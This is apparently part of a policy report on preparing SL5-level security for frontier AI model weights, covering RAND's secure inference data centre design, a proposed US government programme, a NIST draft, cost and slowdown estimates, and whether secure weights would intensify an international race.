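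The example also assumes that the developer will recognise when it needs SL5 and then switch it on. A company that would lose revenue by isolating its best model has a reason to keep deciding that the model isn't dangerous enough yet. If it switched SL5 on in only half the cases where it should, the break-even point would double to $8 billion. Setting a capability threshold in advance would help, though Anthropic's record shows that companies can revise thresholds.

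Even if a developer decides promptly, its weights could be stolen before SL5 is running. If the chance of theft is 20% a year, the chance of losing the weights in that period is about 11% if it lasts six months and 49% if it lasts three years. A state that noticed the preparations might also try harder during those six months, knowing that theft would soon be more difficult.

The developer doesn't have to spend the $3 billion all at once. It can write security features into its chip contracts now, at little cost, and decide on the rest when it knows more about its next models. New buildings are the more urgent expense. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and sometimes impossible to add later. Data centre companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year,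 so each year of waiting adds buildings that someone may have to alter or replace.

### RAND's data centre for finished models

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. In August 2026 RAND published a design for secure data centres for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. It says builders could construct these data centres today with proven technology.

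The two judgements are compatible because the 2026 design gives up much of what makes an ordinary data centre useful. The designers divide the facility into strictly separate parts. They use data diodes, which carry data in only one direction, and mathematically prove that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended. They also include only the features the job requires, from the overall concept down to the circuits, because an attacker can't exploit a feature that isn't there. A diode on an outgoing line still lets answers out, so the developer also needs to strictly limit what an answer can contain.

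Such a centre has few outside connections, unchanging software and tight restrictions on who can enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A military analyst who sends written questions to an unchanging model could probably work within these limits, but a company that sells a coding assistant to millions of people and updates it every week could not.

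Comer and Young made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), which plans an AI data centre that could resist attack by a state. Their design tolerates delays, runs intermittently, has no networking and keeps almost nobody on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential. Comer works at RAND, so their plan is not independent support for RAND's design.

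RAND's design is a poor fit for training and research. Training changes the weights continually and takes in vast amounts of data, and researchers constantly rewrite their software. The design also can't protect a model before it arrives, so a state that copied the weights from the training site a week before the move would still have the whole model.

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, asked whether developers could keep running models for users at all under SL5. RAND's design suggests they could for a small number of users who are willing to wait. The design is much less useful for a model that is automating AI research, which is the use the SL5 standard mainly addresses. RAND says the technology is proven, but its next step is a detailed design and a prototype. The argument that a centre built this way is secure will rest on analysis until skilled attackers have tried to break into a working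 one.

### A national programme and a government draft

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wants the US government to do much of the preparation. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a programme of two to three years, coordinated by the White House, in which:

- the defence research agency DARPA develops ways to rewrite insecure software and prove that it works correctly
- the government shares its technology for making chips resist tampering, and pays for research on better chips
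- officials map the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and consider keeping a reserve of critical parts
- government agencies develop a faster way to vet staff with sensitive access
- the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and deception

For buildings, Nevo would start with a feasibility study and small pilot data centres that run models but do not train them. The pilots could host sensitive government work and, in an emergency, house a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. The government would own the full-scale centres that follow, and companies would help run them, as they do with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

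Nevo argues that preparation does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use the tools until they are needed. This is largely true of research on software and chips, but less true of full-scale secure data centres, which would compete with ordinary ones for electricity, builders and processors. Starting with pilots reduces this competition and would show whether the design works before anyone spends tens of billions of dollars on it.

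The government has so far moved more slowly. For a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, scheduled talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a security framework from its own AI centre. Four days after the workshop ended, NIST opened a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) for public comment. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, identifies new threats and gives basic, voluntary recommendations.

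The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems that give people access, manage the machines, do the calculations and store the data. It leaves the site's perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a companion project. These include most of the items that take longest to prepare, other than chips. A developer that waited for complete government guidance would therefore delay the work the task force wants it to begin.

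NIST could fill a gap in existing security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of centres that train leading models. It finds, for example, that they do not adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that let a developer resume training after a failure. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has a portable copy of the model at that stage. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to existing standards, and the SL5 standard takes the same approach.

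### What SL5 would cost

The few published cost estimates are rough. Thiergart and colleagues do not price any of their 43 controls. Nevo puts full-scale government centres at "tens of billions" of dollars, with no breakdown. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, gave the only estimate for a single company. He guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that this figure was not well calibrated. He added that some of the research might take up to five years.

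Anthropic's revenue and operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $60 billion a year, a third of which would be $20 billion. But the share has probably fallen since Ladish made the guess, because AI companies were far smaller then, and guards, shielded rooms and research do not become 20 times more expensive when a company has 20 times the revenue.

Nevo's figure is also easy to misread, because a full-scale centre includes processors that would be useful anyway. If a secure centre costs $30 billion and an ordinary one with the same processors costs $25 billion, security accounts for $5 billion. Sharing the extra cost would also lower the threshold at which each developer could justify preparing. Suppose that cost were $30 billion instead of the $3 billion in the earlier example. A single developer could justify it only if a year's exposure cost more than $40 billion.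 If four developers shared it equally, the threshold for each would be $10 billion.

#### The cost in speed

Estimates of how much SL5 would slow research are even rarer. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses a hypothetical in which security halves a company's pace to illustrate a slowdown no company could accept, and he thinks most individual measures would slow a company far less. Thiergart says that the strict compartments typical of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much to be practical, and that government clearances take too long for AI companies, but gives no figure for either.

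Suppose a developer leads its rivals by four months. If SL5 slowed its work by 50%, it would lose that lead in eight months. With a 10% slowdown, the lead would last 40 months. SL5 also protects the lead by preventing theft. If there is a 20% chance each year that a rival steals a model and gains the full four months, theft would take an average of 0.8 months a year from the lead, while a 10% slowdown would take 1.2 months. A developer that cared only about its lead would therefore reject SL5 with a 10% slowdown unless the chance of theft exceeded 30% a year. The case for accepting that slowdown depends mostly on the harm a theft would do to outsiders.

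A developer could replace these guesses with a measurement by asking one research team to work under SL5 rules for three months and comparing its progress with that of a similar team. The comparison would be imperfect, because no two projects are the same, but even a rough result would distinguish a 5% slowdown from a 50% one.

### Can anyone stop a state at a bearable price?

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, uses the term "security doomer" for someone who thinks that AI developers can't protect their systems from the strongest states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with this view but takes it seriously. An attacker needs only one way in, and a state can spend a great deal looking for it. The Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's closely guarded uranium plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about $1 billion.

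Governments have failed to protect their secrets too. Ladish describes how China obtained many of the plans for the American F-35, a fighter whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion, partly by hacking the less secure of the fighter's many contractors. Chinese hackers also took about 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts and foreign contacts. An AI developer likewise depends on many suppliers, and if it followed the SL5 standard, it would hold similar files on its staff, because the standard includes a private version of that form.

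Many of the best researchers at AI companies are not American citizens, so requiring everyone to hold a government clearance would exclude people the companies can't replace. Brundage also accepts that extreme secrecy could destroy the advantage it is meant to protect.

He replies that the strictest protection should cover only weights, and only those of some models, with companies and governments sharing the cost. Most research ideas would get weaker protection. Weights suit strict protection because the files are enormous and almost nobody needs to read them directly.

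Brundage also points to secrets that people have kept while continuing to use them. Nuclear weapons have to be ready for use at all times, yet no terrorist group has stolen and used one. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities guard a few private keys on which much of the world's online commerce depends. These keys are the closer comparison to model weights, because billions of people benefit from them every day without seeing them. But a key fits in a small sealed device, whereas a leading model runs on thousands of chips that need power, cooling and repair, so the developer has to protect a whole data centre, which gives an attacker far more to exploit.

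Brundage's goal is to make the weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate, which is more modest than perfect security. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train at the end of 2025, so a state with enough chips might give up on a theft that would cost $1 billion. A state that couldn't get the chips might still go ahead, because it would have no cheaper way to obtain the model.

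On this evidence, the pessimists are probably right about protecting an entire AI company, with all its conversations, code and customers. Brundage's argument is stronger for a small number of finished models, especially now that RAND has a design for protecting them. Models still in training fall in between, and both sides are guessing about those.

Protection that might not work can still be worth buying in advance. If SL5 had only a one-in-four chance of working against the strongest states, the $3 billion preparation would break even if preventable losses were $16 billion a year. That is less than the $22 billion a year in the version of the example in which one theft in 100 leads to catastrophe.

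### Would safer weights encourage a race?

Strong security might intensify competition between states to build very powerful AI. If the losing state can steal the winner's model within weeks, winning brings only a short advantage and losing does little lasting harm. Better security increases both the value of winning and the fear of losing, so each state has more reason to hurry.

In an invented example, having the only such model is worth $50 billion a month to a state. If theft ends the advantage after three months, a programme that raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth $15 billion. If secure weights make the advantage last a year, the same programme is worth $60 billion. A government might take more risks with safety when winning is worth more.

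This argument is plausible, but it exaggerates the effect of weight security, because rivals can also catch up by training on a model's answers, hiring its researchers or finding the same ideas themselves. If they would catch up within six months anyway, securing the weights extends the advantage from three months to six, and the programme is worth $30 billion instead of $60 billion.

Weak security has its own dangers. Ladish argues that a group willing to steal a model would probably be less careful with it than its developer. Even if the developer planned to watch the model closely and limit what it can do, a thief who felt behind in a race might skip those precautions or train the model further to make it stronger. Theft also adds another competitor with a leading model, which can intensify a race.

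A leader with well-protected weights can slow down to test a model because a rival won't steal it and carry on developing it. If the leader expects the model to be stolen, it has little to gain from waiting. Even with secure weights, a leader may choose to race ahead, so whether protection leads to more caution depends on who is in the lead and what they want. Two states that agreed to pause would also need secure weights, or each would worry that the other had a stolen copy.

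Rivals that can't steal a model might try to sabotage it. Thiergart expects this temptation to grow as AI begins to automate research, because a delay of a few weeks could then decide who leads. Covert sabotage might slow a developer's work for a long time before anyone noticed. The risk of sabotage is a reason to have strong security even after rivals have caught up and are less interested in stealing the weights. A budget that covers only protection against theft would therefore be too small. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to protect models from tampering and disruption as well.

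The racing objection seems a better reason to combine security with agreements between states than to leave weights exposed. A state can benefit from exposed weights only by stealing them, and nobody can choose which state or criminal steals them first.

### Who should pay

In the option example, the developer bears half of the $4 billion cost of a year's exposure, so preparation is worth $1.5 billion to the company and another $1.5 billion to everyone else. A government could make up the difference with a grant of $1.5 billion, or it could require the company to prepare and pay the full $3 billion. The advantage of a requirement is that the company creating the danger pays for the protection, and the rule would also apply to its competitors.

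A subsidy for the richest developers would be hard to justify. Anthropic held $131 billion in the autumn of 2026 and could pay $3 billion from its own funds. The government would also risk paying for work the company would have done anyway to protect its profits.

Public money makes more sense for things that help every developer. A company that paid for research on secure chips would share the benefits with its rivals, since they buy from the same manufacturers. Brundage suggests public funding for this research and tax credits to bring secure chips to market sooner. He would also fund free software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. Public money suits pilot centres too, because the whole industry could learn what works from one well-tested building.

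AI developers cannot buy some defences from private suppliers. These include secret intelligence, checks against classified records, and mock attacks by people who have run top-priority state operations. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of leading AI developers is a national security responsibility, which Washington should not leave to private business decisions. Their argument is convincing for these defences, but less so as a reason for taxpayers to pay for a company's guards, encryption and building work.

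Governments can also reward preparation without paying for it directly. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given security level. Cheaper electricity is a strong incentive because the industry uses so much of it, though it is still a subsidy if other customers make up the difference.

Full-scale centres are the hardest case. If the government pays tens of billions of dollars for them, it will reasonably expect to own them, as Nevo proposes. The companies and the public would then have to trust it not to misuse its control of the buildings that hold the most powerful models. Pilot centres carry less of this risk because they would hold only a few models. Congress could pay for pilots now and decide who should own the full-scale centres after seeing how the pilots perform.
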